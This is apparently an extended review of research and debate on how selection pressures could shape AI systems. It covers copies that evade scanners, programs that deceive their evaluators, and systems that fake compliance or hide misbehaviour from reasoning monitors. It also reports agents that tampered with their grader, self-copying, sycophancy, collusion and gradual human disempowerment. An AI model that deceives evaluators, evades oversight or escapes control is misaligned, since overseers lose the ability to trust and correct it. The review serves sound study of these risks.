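Boudry and Friederich suggest that even AI systems beyond human control might not evolve blindly, because intelligent systems could plan their own development. But planning by each system would not end selection among them. In Hanson's model, for example, the settlers could plan every voyage carefully, and those who planned to move fastest would still end up occupying the frontier.

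### A warning from evolutionary biology

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels warn that AI may soon be able to evolve in the full Darwinian sense. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. These correspond closely to domesticated and feral evolution. In experiments with very simple self-copying programs, ecosystem conditions have reliably produced cheats and parasites.

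*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes a risk even in the breeder scenario. Farmers bred animals and plants for traits that did not affect human control over their reproduction, such as milk yield in cows. But AI developers select for intelligence, which makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

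However, an AI could harm people without being cleverer than they are. The rabies virus has evolved to manipulate mammals although it has no intelligence. An AI that copied itself efficiently could also harm people without being hostile, because it would sooner or later use up resources they need to survive.

AI could also evolve faster than any organism. A copy of an AI can inherit everything the original learned, whereas a child does not inherit the languages its parents studied. An AI system might also work out what change it needs and make it, instead of waiting for a useful mutation to arise by chance as organisms do. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes from quite different bacteria. Brooks is not convinced that AI already amounts to a "major transition" in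 evolution, meaning a change on the scale of the step from single cells to many-celled life. The trends that Müller and colleagues describe also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

Müller and colleagues' most general warning is that imperfect control of copying selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, no new copies are being made, and a scanner deletes 99 percent of the copies it can detect each week. A hundred of the million have a quirk that makes them undetectable. After one week, about 10,000 detectable copies remain along with the 100 hidden ones. After two weeks there are about 100 of each, and after three weeks 99 percent of the surviving copies are hidden. If the scanner deleted only half of the detectable copies each week, hidden copies would take about thirteen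 weeks to become half of the total.

Strict control therefore selects faster for copies that escape, but it also leaves fewer copies and can succeed completely if it comes early. If there had been only a thousand copies, probably none would have been hidden, and the scanner would have removed nearly all of them within two weeks.

Müller and colleagues therefore want humans to have central and complete control over how AI systems reproduce. They propose restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators also need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require such controls, and propose adding this assessment to existing risk management. According to Steven Novella's summary in The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), Müller and colleagues also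 suggest letting AI evolve only inside a sealed computing environment and releasing the results after testing. Novella wonders whether this would be enough, since a deceptive system might behave well until its release.

### Do many breeders still count as breeders?

Müller and colleagues accuse Boudry and Friederich of assuming centralised control over copying. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so hobbyists, customers and competitors all help to decide which versions spread. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that breeding doesn't require central control. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, often without much thought. Because these people wanted different things, their dogs developed in many directions, and Boudry expects a similar variety to make it less likely that all AI becomes selfish. This is a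 good reply for traits that only some owners want, but it doesn't address traits that help a system spread whoever owns it, such as seeming more useful than it is.

Müller and colleagues also argue that later users can undo a developer's selection for docility. A platform might select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and a criminal might select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry accepts this but blames the people involved, as one would blame tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. Boudry considers it misleading to call such systems selfish, just as it would be to say that poodle genes manipulate us into breeding fluffy dogs. This objection to the word is reasonable, but it doesn't reduce the harm these systems do.

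Boudry observes that chess programs now far outplay the best grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that ability does not bring a desire to dominate. But unlike skill at chess, skill at writing software could help a system get out of a computer. If selection ever did reward escape, a system bred for general intelligence would be much better equipped for it than a chess program.

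In *Domesticated, not feral*, a PNAS commentary of July 2026 that condenses these arguments, Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but argues that its nearness has been overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding under human control can also go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 99 percent chance of seeing no such failure. Yet a million copies that each do one task a day will fail about once a day.

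Müller and colleagues add that there is a trade-off between how useful and how controllable AI systems are, and that some systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions. They grant that evolution did not cause this copying, but say the copying could allow feral evolution to begin. Since the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they think regulators should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

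Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always had to judge by outward traits, and that precaution can also do harm. He says opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, led to tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness. Boudry also denies that present AI systems deceive people in the biological sense. He argues that a moth's false markings help its genes spread, while a chatbot's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. The claim about chatbots is doubtful. If users give higher ratings to an assistant that flatters them with falsehoods, and developers use those ratings to decide what to copy, then its spread does depend on fooling people.

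### What feral AI might do

Boudry thinks it plausible that AI will go feral at some point, through accident or malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects an arms race rather than the end of the world. The closest comparison is with computer viruses. A new virus spreads until defenders recognise it and update their software, and decades of this have produced no true catastrophe. Well-behaved AI could likewise hunt down feral AI. Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In Boudry's view, feral AI would threaten humanity's existence only if a system improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

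The record of computer viruses is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them do not evolve. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, since they multiply without any source of variation. Defenders have mainly been competing with human programmers, who have to write each new virus. The comparison with parasites also has limits, because a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, while AI systems that could run their own power stations and computers would not need people. Early humans driving many large animals extinct might then be a closer comparison. Boudry replies that this case set a uniquely intelligent species against large and dumb animals, whereas feral AI would have to compete with benign, domesticated AI. So the outcome would depend partly on how much of the world's AI was still domesticated when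 the first feral systems appeared.

Domestication might also leave AI poorly equipped for life in the wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, notes that domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive there, though many populations have managed to. A feral AI might at first keep some of the docility its developers gave it, as feral dogs do. How long it stayed docile would depend on whether docile systems spread as well as others.

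### Pleasing people and serving them

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Boudry and Friederich. Living things must keep rebuilding themselves to survive, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do this. A thirsty animal will travel far to find water. An AI whose data centre lost power would stop, and would do nothing to restore the supply. Heylighen argues that AI systems produce things for others and take their goals from users, who select them for being useful. Training adds to this pressure by rewarding the answers that people prefer. In Heylighen's view, the result is a submissive system that flatters its users and has no motive to dominate them.

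Heylighen sees a different danger in this, which is that chatbots may reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions, and links this to cases of paranoia, psychosis and suicide. Heylighen calls sycophancy the opposite of selfishness, but it could count as selfishness under Hendrycks's definition. A chatbot that spreads because it flatters people, while making some of them ill, is spreading its own information at their expense, whether or not it wants anything. Heylighen's account gives good reason to doubt that today's systems secretly want power, but much less reason to think that selection by users will produce systems that are good for those users.

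### Who controls what breeders breed for

Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and Müller and colleagues all agree that feral evolution, meaning evolution without human supervision, would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems competing for survival in this way over many generations might seek dominance and aggressively resist attempts to switch them off. The disagreement is about what happens before evolution becomes feral, and whether people who compete with one another keep control of which traits they breed for.

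Control over copying does not guarantee a result that people want. Suppose the burglars in a town always choose the house with the least frightening dog. Every family would be content with a gentle dog if the neighbours had gentle dogs too, but each wants one a little fiercer than the dog next door, so breeders supply fiercer dogs every year. After twenty years the town is full of dangerous dogs. Nobody wanted this result, even though people chose every mating and the dogs' evolution was therefore domesticated throughout.

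Competition made flying safer because crashes kill an airline's own customers and are widely reported, and passengers can choose another airline. Competition among AI developers could improve safety the same way when a system's faults hurt the people who chose it and show up early. If the faults mainly hurt other people, or appear only after the system has spread widely, competition could select for traits that no developer wanted, even if developers controlled every copy.

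## What models and experiments show about selection on AI

In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a mathematical model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, and Cowen wanted one for AI that included two simple facts. First, people use and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI will evolve to please us, at least for a while. Second, people can offer AI systems the equivalent of an employment contract that rewards good results, and can stop investing in systems that shirk. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and Cowen asked how well tested a model should be before anyone announces such a figure.

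Models published in 2026 do give people a say in which AI systems spread.

### AI systems that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines that AI systems write their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system gets. People cannot control which designs a system proposes. They can only run more copies of the designs they like and fewer of the rest, so a system's fitness is the computing power that people give to its descendants.

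Average fitness may not rise when programs design their successors. In biology, average fitness provably rises or stays level if offspring are exact copies, because the Price equation's term for changes between parents and offspring is then zero. But a program may change almost everything about the successor it designs, so that term could be large, and it could be negative.

Harris represents the possible designs as a tree. One program is at the root, each program can propose several successors, and no design appears twice. In this model, fitness can fall forever if every program proposes only one successor and each is slightly worse than the last, because people have no better design to choose.

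Even when there is a choice, the most successful program today may not have the most successful descendants. Suppose program A earns enough computing power for three successors, but each of its descendants earns enough for only one. Program B and all its descendants earn enough for two each. After one step, A has three descendants and B has two, so A looks like the better choice. After ten steps, A still has three and B has 1,024. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a program's descendants its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

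To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of proposing a "locked" copy of itself, which performs as well as the original and only copies itself. If fitness has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach. Suppose that maximum is 10 and η is 5 percent. Eventually a program with a fitness of 9.9 appears, and its locked copies multiply by 9.9 at every step. At least 5 percent of unlocked programs' successors are locked, so the unlocked population multiplies by at most 9.5 and falls behind.

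Under a weaker condition, where each program has only a 5 percent chance of proposing a successor at least as good as itself, Harris can guarantee only a long-run growth factor of 0.5, and at that rate the population would shrink. If fitness has no ceiling, even locking may leave a large share of poor programs, because each breakthrough's descendants can outnumber all earlier programs and include many failures.

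These results concern fitness, and people may give computing power to programs that do not deserve it. In an example from Harris, a program's fitness is the sum of what it earns through real ability, at most 10, and what it gains by deceiving the people who evaluate it, at most 3. The highest possible fitness is therefore 13. Under η-locking, evolution leads to a population that averages 13, which is possible only if its programs are all as able and as deceptive as they can be.

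The result depends on deception being an advantage. Harris assumes that deception does not reduce a program's ability and that successors inherit the two traits independently. The model leaves out the possibility that evaluators who catch a deceptive program will cut off its computing power altogether, which would make deception a handicap. It also leaves out communication between AI systems, alliances and the merging of code from different programs.

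Harris suggests using automated tests to allocate computing power, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. Systems might still cheat the tests, as Harris grants, and some already do. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

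A good average would also not be enough if one bad program could cause a catastrophe. Harris shows that the expected outcome can then be disastrous even when nearly all programs are close to the best possible.

### Tests that miss what matters

The amount of deception that selection produces depends on how well the tests measure what people care about. Eicher (2026) explores this with a computer simulation in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated AI system holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a real value, which is the good or harm it does in the world. Systems with higher scores leave more copies, while real value has no direct effect on copying. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

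When test scores were unrelated to real value, a quarter of the beliefs were deceptive at the start, meaning they scored well but were harmful. Selection raised this share to about 35 percent because it removed beliefs that scored badly and kept the deceptive ones. When scores matched real value perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive. How well the tests tracked real value mattered much more than how strongly they influenced copying.

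In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters, one benign, one neutral and one deceptive. The deceptive cluster supplied only 10 percent of the beliefs, but about 32 percent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. This probably exaggerates the growth, since the final count also includes any belief from the neutral cluster that does slight harm. The deceptive share grew because neutral beliefs scored poorly and died out, while deceptive ones scored as well on the test as benign ones.

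Mutation replaced some of a copy's beliefs at random, which gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, mutation raised the average score from about 0.70 to 0.96, but the average real value remained slightly negative, which someone watching only the scores would have missed.

Eicher also compared several remedies. Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the systems' real value when used alone. Gradually improving evaluators' ability to recognise real value reduced the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points but also lowered scores. Combining both measures with mutation reduced the deceptive share by about 9 points and left scores roughly unchanged. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

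Eicher chose the relationship between test scores and real value in the simulation, so its results can't show how far the two diverge in actual AI systems. The simulation also leaves out accidents that would expose harmful beliefs, so nobody withdraws a system because of its beliefs, however harmful they are.

### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao's model gives people a more active role. An AI copy can put all its resources into making more copies, or it can use some of them to provide a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure. Lo and Zhao call copies that provide the service aligned and the others self-directed. Aligned copies have fewer resources left for copying, so one might expect self-directed copies to take over.

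Selection favors helpful AI only if people treat the systems that helped them better than the systems that did not. If helpful AI makes people richer and better able to run computers, but all AI lineages benefit equally, the lineage that made sacrifices to help gains no advantage over its rivals.

Such treatment matters most after a disaster. Copies in one lineage share weights, software and often data centres, so a single fault or power failure can disable nearly all of them at once. This could affect thousands of copies. In September 2026, OpenAI reported using roughly 10,000 agents simultaneously on one mathematical problem. People do much of the repair after such a shock. If they first restore the copies that have been useful to them, a lineage with many aligned copies keeps more of its population to regrow from. Helping people then slows a lineage's growth in good times but reduces its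 losses in a disaster.

Suppose one period in ten brings a shock. Self-directed copies double in a normal period, but only 1 percent survive a shock. Aligned copies multiply by 1.6 in a normal period, and half survive a shock. In a third lineage, each copy has an even chance of being aligned or self-directed, so the lineage is evenly split again after each shock.

| Lineage | Normal period | Shock | 1,000 copies after nine normal periods and one shock | Long-run growth per period |
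|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | × 2 | × 0.01 | about 5,000 | 1.18 |
| All aligned | × 1.6 | × 0.5 | about 34,000 | 1.42 |
| Even mix | × 1.8 | × 0.255 | about 51,000 | 1.48 |

The self-directed lineage has the highest average growth over a single period. It multiplies by 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1.8, compared with 1.49 for the aligned lineage. But growth compounds, so losing 99 percent of its copies in bad periods reduces its long-run growth to 2^0.9 × 0.01^0.1, or about 1.18 per period. The even mix grows more slowly in normal periods but avoids near-extinction in bad ones. With these numbers, the ideal share of aligned copies is about 48 percent, so the even mix is close to the best possible.

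Lineages that happen to behave in this way become more common, even though no AI system in this example cares about people or plans for a disaster. If the copies in a lineage all acted alike in every period, however, the lineage could not spread its risk. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours either complete alignment or none. With the numbers above, always helping would still beat never helping, but alignment is generally harder to sustain when copies act alike.

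### How the insurance can fail

The arrangement depends on people recognising which systems helped them. Self-directed copies that people restore by mistake get the same protection without the slower growth that comes with alignment. Suppose that a shock strikes in 2 percent of AI generations, where a generation is one cycle of training and use, and that alignment reduces a copy's normal growth by 10 percent. By Lo and Zhao's formula, selection then favours some alignment only if people make the right choice more than about 86 percent of the time. Even if they never make a mistake, selection favours an aligned share of only 20 percent, because shocks are too rare for the protection from a larger share to outweigh the lost growth.

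For selection to favor aligned copies, AI systems must also remain dependent on human repair. In the example with one shock in ten periods, suppose a lineage learns to restore another 30 percent of its copies without help. Then 31 percent of its self-directed copies survive a shock, and 80 percent of its aligned ones. The aligned copies keep their 49-point advantage, but the self-directed lineage now grows by a factor of 1.66 per period and the even mix by only 1.60. The ideal share of aligned copies drops to zero, because human rescue no longer makes up for their slower growth between shocks. In the case with shocks in 2 percent of generations, this happens once a lineage can restore about a fifth as many copies as people can, however accurately people choose which copies to restore.

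A lineage could gain this independence by putting resources into its own repair systems. In the model, helping people and self-repair are competing ways for a lineage to protect itself, and selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. If repair technology improves steadily, alignment may therefore show no decline for a long time and then disappear abruptly.

AI can also become less dependent on humans without any new technology. Engineers who can restore a million copies can rescue a whole population of one million, but only a tenth of a population of ten million. As the AI population grows, each copy gets less human help relative to what it can do for itself. Lo and Zhao show that if the population can keep growing without human help, this dilution eventually eliminates alignment permanently.

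People may also stop choosing AI systems carefully. Suppose a thousand firms use AI, and one of them pays investigators to find out which systems really benefit people before it helps to repair any. If AI becomes more helpful as a result, the other 999 firms benefit just as much without paying. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and people tend to let others pay for it. In the model, people who don't check gradually replace people who do, until there is too little checking to sustain any alignment. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it.

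Lo and Zhao model checking as an inherited habit that declines because people who have it leave fewer descendants. Societies rarely abandon a practice that way. A state could pay for checking out of taxes, as it does for food inspectors. The model gives a good reason not to leave checking to individual users, but it is a poor basis for predicting that nobody will do it.

### Rewards and survival

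Cowen's idea of a contract has a rough counterpart in the model, since people can also reward aligned copies in normal periods, for example with extra computing power. If the reward raises these copies' growth by more than helping reduces it, selection favours complete alignment, even if shocks are rare. The reward needed depends on how often people give it to the right system. When they are right 75 percent of the time, 75 percent of aligned copies receive it, but so do 25 percent of self-directed ones. The aligned copies' average advantage is therefore only half the reward, so offsetting a 10 percent loss of growth from helping takes a 20 percent reward. The reward needed falls to 11 percent at 95 percent accuracy, but at 55 percent accuracy people would have to double the normal growth of every copy they rewarded.

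Selection can preserve some alignment but too little to keep humanity alive. If each self-directed copy does as much harm as an aligned copy does good, at least half the copies must be aligned for the human population to keep growing once AI systems vastly outnumber people. With shocks in 2 percent of generations, a 10 percent reproductive disadvantage for aligned copies and no rewards for alignment, selection favours an aligned share of at most 20 percent. If the AI population can outgrow humanity without human help, people die out even though many AI systems still serve them.

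An AI population that cannot repair itself at all is less dangerous, because it depends on people for repairs. As people decline, so does their ability to restore AI, and the next shocks cut back the AI systems that were harming them. Butler hoped that machines would be kind because they needed us. This result supports a weaker version of that hope, in which machines may do people a great deal of harm but cannot wipe them out.

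Between these cases, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated a world in which a larger human population could restore more AI copies, so AI had more to gain from being aligned. They ran the simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only the timing of the shocks. In 52 percent of the runs, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations, and from then on each population helped the other to grow. In one successful run, five shocks hit the AI population during the first human generation, compared with only one in a run that ended badly. The early shocks gave people time by slowing the growth of AI.

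Lo and Zhao tested how often selection would favour enough alignment by drawing 400,000 combinations of parameters at random from ranges they considered illustrative. Without rewards, and with AI wholly dependent on human repair, it did so in only 2.4 percent of the combinations. A reward of 20 percent raised this to 36 percent, and more favourable ranges for accuracy, costs, shocks and the required share raised it to 99.7 percent even without rewards. Lo and Zhao stress that these percentages are not probabilities of survival. There is no record of such shocks from which to estimate their frequency, and the effect of AI on human population growth is also an assumption.

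### Penalties, and what happens after they end

People can also stop AI systems that behave badly from spreading, but Lo and Zhao find that harsher penalties do not always produce better behaviour. In their example, honest compliance reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking compliance by 15 percent, and escaping human control by 20 percent. Inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Honest systems grow fastest only if the penalty cuts a system's growth by between about 12 and 56 percent. Below that range, self-directed systems that accept the penalty grow faster. Above it, systems that fake compliance do, because inspectors sometimes punish an honest system by mistake but never catch one that fakes compliance.

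The assumption that disguises always work favours the fakers, but Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment with a similar result. Researchers penalised AI systems for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the systems learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it.

Even penalties that establish real alignment may not have a lasting effect. After they end, lineages grow or shrink according to the rewards and repairs people still provide. Suppose people restore all systems alike, but alignment makes a fully aligned lineage shrink by 5 percent per AI generation relative to a self-directed one. If 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the aligned lineage's relative size falls to about 8 percent (0.95⁵⁰) of what it was. This can happen only if self-directed systems still exist or arise again.

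The decline can also be so slow that anyone checking twenty years after the controls ended would probably conclude that alignment had lasted. In simulations where people continued to favour aligned systems after that point, the average aligned share during the first human generation was at least 87 percent. It eventually fell to between 20 and 48 percent, depending on the parameters, and typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to that level. In one case the final share was below what people needed to survive.

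### Language models that compete for an audience

Experiments on real AI systems cover much shorter periods, but researchers can observe how a system responds to competition instead of assuming it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another AI system played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

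The gains were modest. After the version of training with comments, the Llama model's sales pitches won about 56 percent of contests against the untrained model's, and the Qwen model's posts won 57.5 percent. The researchers checked for harmful content by having another AI system compare each message with the facts the model had been given. The models had explicit instructions to be truthful, but the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, and the share of Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

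Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was the Llama model's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent even though the posts became more popular. Competition for attention therefore does not always reward falsehood, even in this artificial setting. The trade-off was also less simple than the paper's summary suggests. The 6.3 percent gain in sales and 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing it cites together come from different versions of the training. The version with the larger gain in sales raised misrepresentation by only about 6 percent, from 2.3 to 2.4 percent of pitches.

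El and Zou also tested sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to what persuades real ones. But these people only said which pitch made them more likely to buy. In a real market, customers who receive a product that doesn't match its description can return it and warn others, and courts can punish false advertising. The experiment shows that a model can become less honest when its training rewards persuasion. It cannot show whether dishonest sellers would still be ahead after several years, or how rival companies would respond to one another, because each model went through this training only once.

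### Agents that learn from their own rewards

An AI system can also change after training. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied agents that read a record of their earlier decisions and rewards before each new decision. The weights did not change, so anything the agents learned came from this record.

In one experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either with a computing tool or by reasoning alone. The tool cost more but often helped with hard problems. The researchers trained some agents to use it when appropriate, then gave them easy problems that they could solve without it. After five easy problems, one group of trained agents used the tool on only 17 percent of hard problems, down from 57 percent at the start, and its accuracy on those problems fell from 59 to 45 percent. The untrained version of the same model also used the tool less, but its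 accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points.

The agents were harming their own interests, although Han and colleagues describe this as a drift towards self-interested behaviour. Skipping the tool saved half a unit, while a correct answer to a hard problem earned five. The group whose accuracy fell from 59 to 45 percent therefore lost about 0.7 units per hard problem in missed rewards and saved only 0.2. These agents had wrongly applied what they learned on easy problems to hard ones, which is a weakness but not evidence that they had become selfish.

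A second experiment bears more directly on the worry about competition. Eight agents each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent, and if too few did, it shrank by 20 percent. Agents that refused kept what they had. The researchers had trained some of the agents not to collude. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, training reduced the initial rate from 77 percent to 57 or 36 percent, depending on the method. But every agent could see the others' past choices and the results. In one run with trained agents, five colluded in the first round and succeeded, seven colluded in the second, and all eight did in the third.

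When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts usually failed, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the third round. The same agents could therefore end up honest or corrupt depending on how hard it was to profit from the first offence. This suggests that regulators may be able to curb collusion by making early offences fail, without changing the agents.

Training held up better in a third experiment, where two groups of agents bargained over a number for six rounds, one assigned to raise it and the other to lower it. Untrained agents increasingly gave in to the other side, but agents trained to keep to their role rarely did in any round. Alignment training can therefore withstand at least some pressure from experience, although Han and colleagues emphasise how easily it gives way.

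Behaviour spread in these experiments because agents imitated what had worked. No agent was copied, or removed for earning too little, and erasing the agents' records would have returned them to their original state. This would become selection among AI systems if a company gave the records of its highest-earning agents to all its new ones. Collusion could then pass from one generation of agents to the next, unless the company checked how the earlier agents had made their money.

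## How humans could lose control without any AI seeking power

Models that learn to mislead customers and agents that learn to collude are AI systems whose own behaviour has gone wrong. People could also lose control of their future while every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Their argument makes six claims:

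1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two things keep these systems serving people. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
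4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it easier to lose influence over the rest.
6. If the losses continue everywhere, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

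Most of the argument depends on the second claim. Elections and boycotts are easy to notice, but it is harder to see how far governments and businesses serve people because they need their work, since no society has ever managed without it. Even brutal regimes have needed farmers, soldiers and clerks, and have eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state whose farms and armies ran without people would not have to meet those needs to survive.

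### The economy

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of gross domestic product (the value of everything a country produces in a year) for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. The figures overlap because workers spend much of their pay. People in rich countries can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want the money that coffee drinkers earn in their own jobs. If AI did all those jobs, most coffee drinkers would lose their wages, and businesses would have less reason to supply them with coffee or anything else.

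Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do both, and employers have reasons to let it. They can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. They must also pay people a minimum wage and contribute to their social security, while few comparable rules apply to AI. The expectation of automation can also encourage it. A student who thinks that AI will soon read X-rays has little reason to train as a radiologist, so hospitals later have fewer radiologists and more reason to buy the AI.

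Wages may not fall early enough to serve as a warning. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified scenario, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. A decade of rising pay would therefore be weak evidence against their argument.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive all the income in an economy, which then grows a hundredfold while their total income only doubles. They are richer than before, but they now receive only 2 percent of the income, and the other 98 percent of economic activity serves something other than them. This is relative disempowerment, which resembles value erosion. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall. In absolute disempowerment, people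 struggle to meet basic needs. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until food and housing become unaffordable, even though entertainment costs almost nothing.

### Culture

Ideas, customs and stories have always needed people to spread them. Some spread because they are useful, like recipes and methods of settling disputes, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. The harm was limited because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates, an idea could spread among them regardless of its effect on people.

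Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The example supports only part of the claim. Machines could easily reproduce Sydney, but it first spread because people found it fascinating.

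AI could also speed up cultural change. It took people years to learn to distrust spam and recognise addictive features of social media. They may have less time to adapt if AI tests thousands of new kinds of persuasion and keeps whatever works.

Humans could lose relative influence over culture without human culture appearing to decline. Many Indigenous artists in North America now have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors did, yet their cultures have little influence within the modern states around them. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish as a small part of a culture that AI mostly produces. A loss of cultural influence is harder to assess than a loss of income, because culture shapes what people want. People who grew up with AI companions might not miss the influence that earlier generations had.

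### The state

Kulveit and colleagues, like Dafoe, think that governments have treated citizens better partly because they needed them, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials as well as workers. They argue that autocratic governments' investment in education and the rule of law in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

A state that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to invest in its people. It would also have less reason to fear them. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated forces that reliably obeyed the government would remove this check, and AI surveillance could help the government stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, but politicians who relied on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones would understand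 less and less of what they were voting for.

The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and therefore need little from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Their citizens have little say in government, but their rulers have used oil money to provide for them. Oil states are therefore better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

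Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy when it discovered its oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. But the Norwegian government still needs nurses, soldiers and taxpayers. No country has yet tested whether democracy can last when the state doesn't need its citizens' work or taxes.

### How a loss in one system spreads

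The three systems can correct each other, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on each other can also work against people. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and use the extra profit to lobby harder.

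Even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would make up for the economic loss, but citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it, giving it power over them. Letting officials regulate AI-made culture would give them more control over what voters hear. Giving voters more power would protect people against officials, but leave the state more exposed to whoever shapes voters' opinions. These are reasons to expect corrections to be difficult, but they don't show that every correction would fail. Welfare states already pay pensions to millions of people who can still vote.

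### Related accounts

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) helps explain why people might not notice what they were losing. Trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test many messages to find which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but no such test can show whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Better AI will widen the gap between progress on goals that are easy to measure and progress on goals that are not. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors might grow rich on paper while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually choosing measures would also become too complicated for people, and they would hand it to AI that was itself pursuing something easy to measure.

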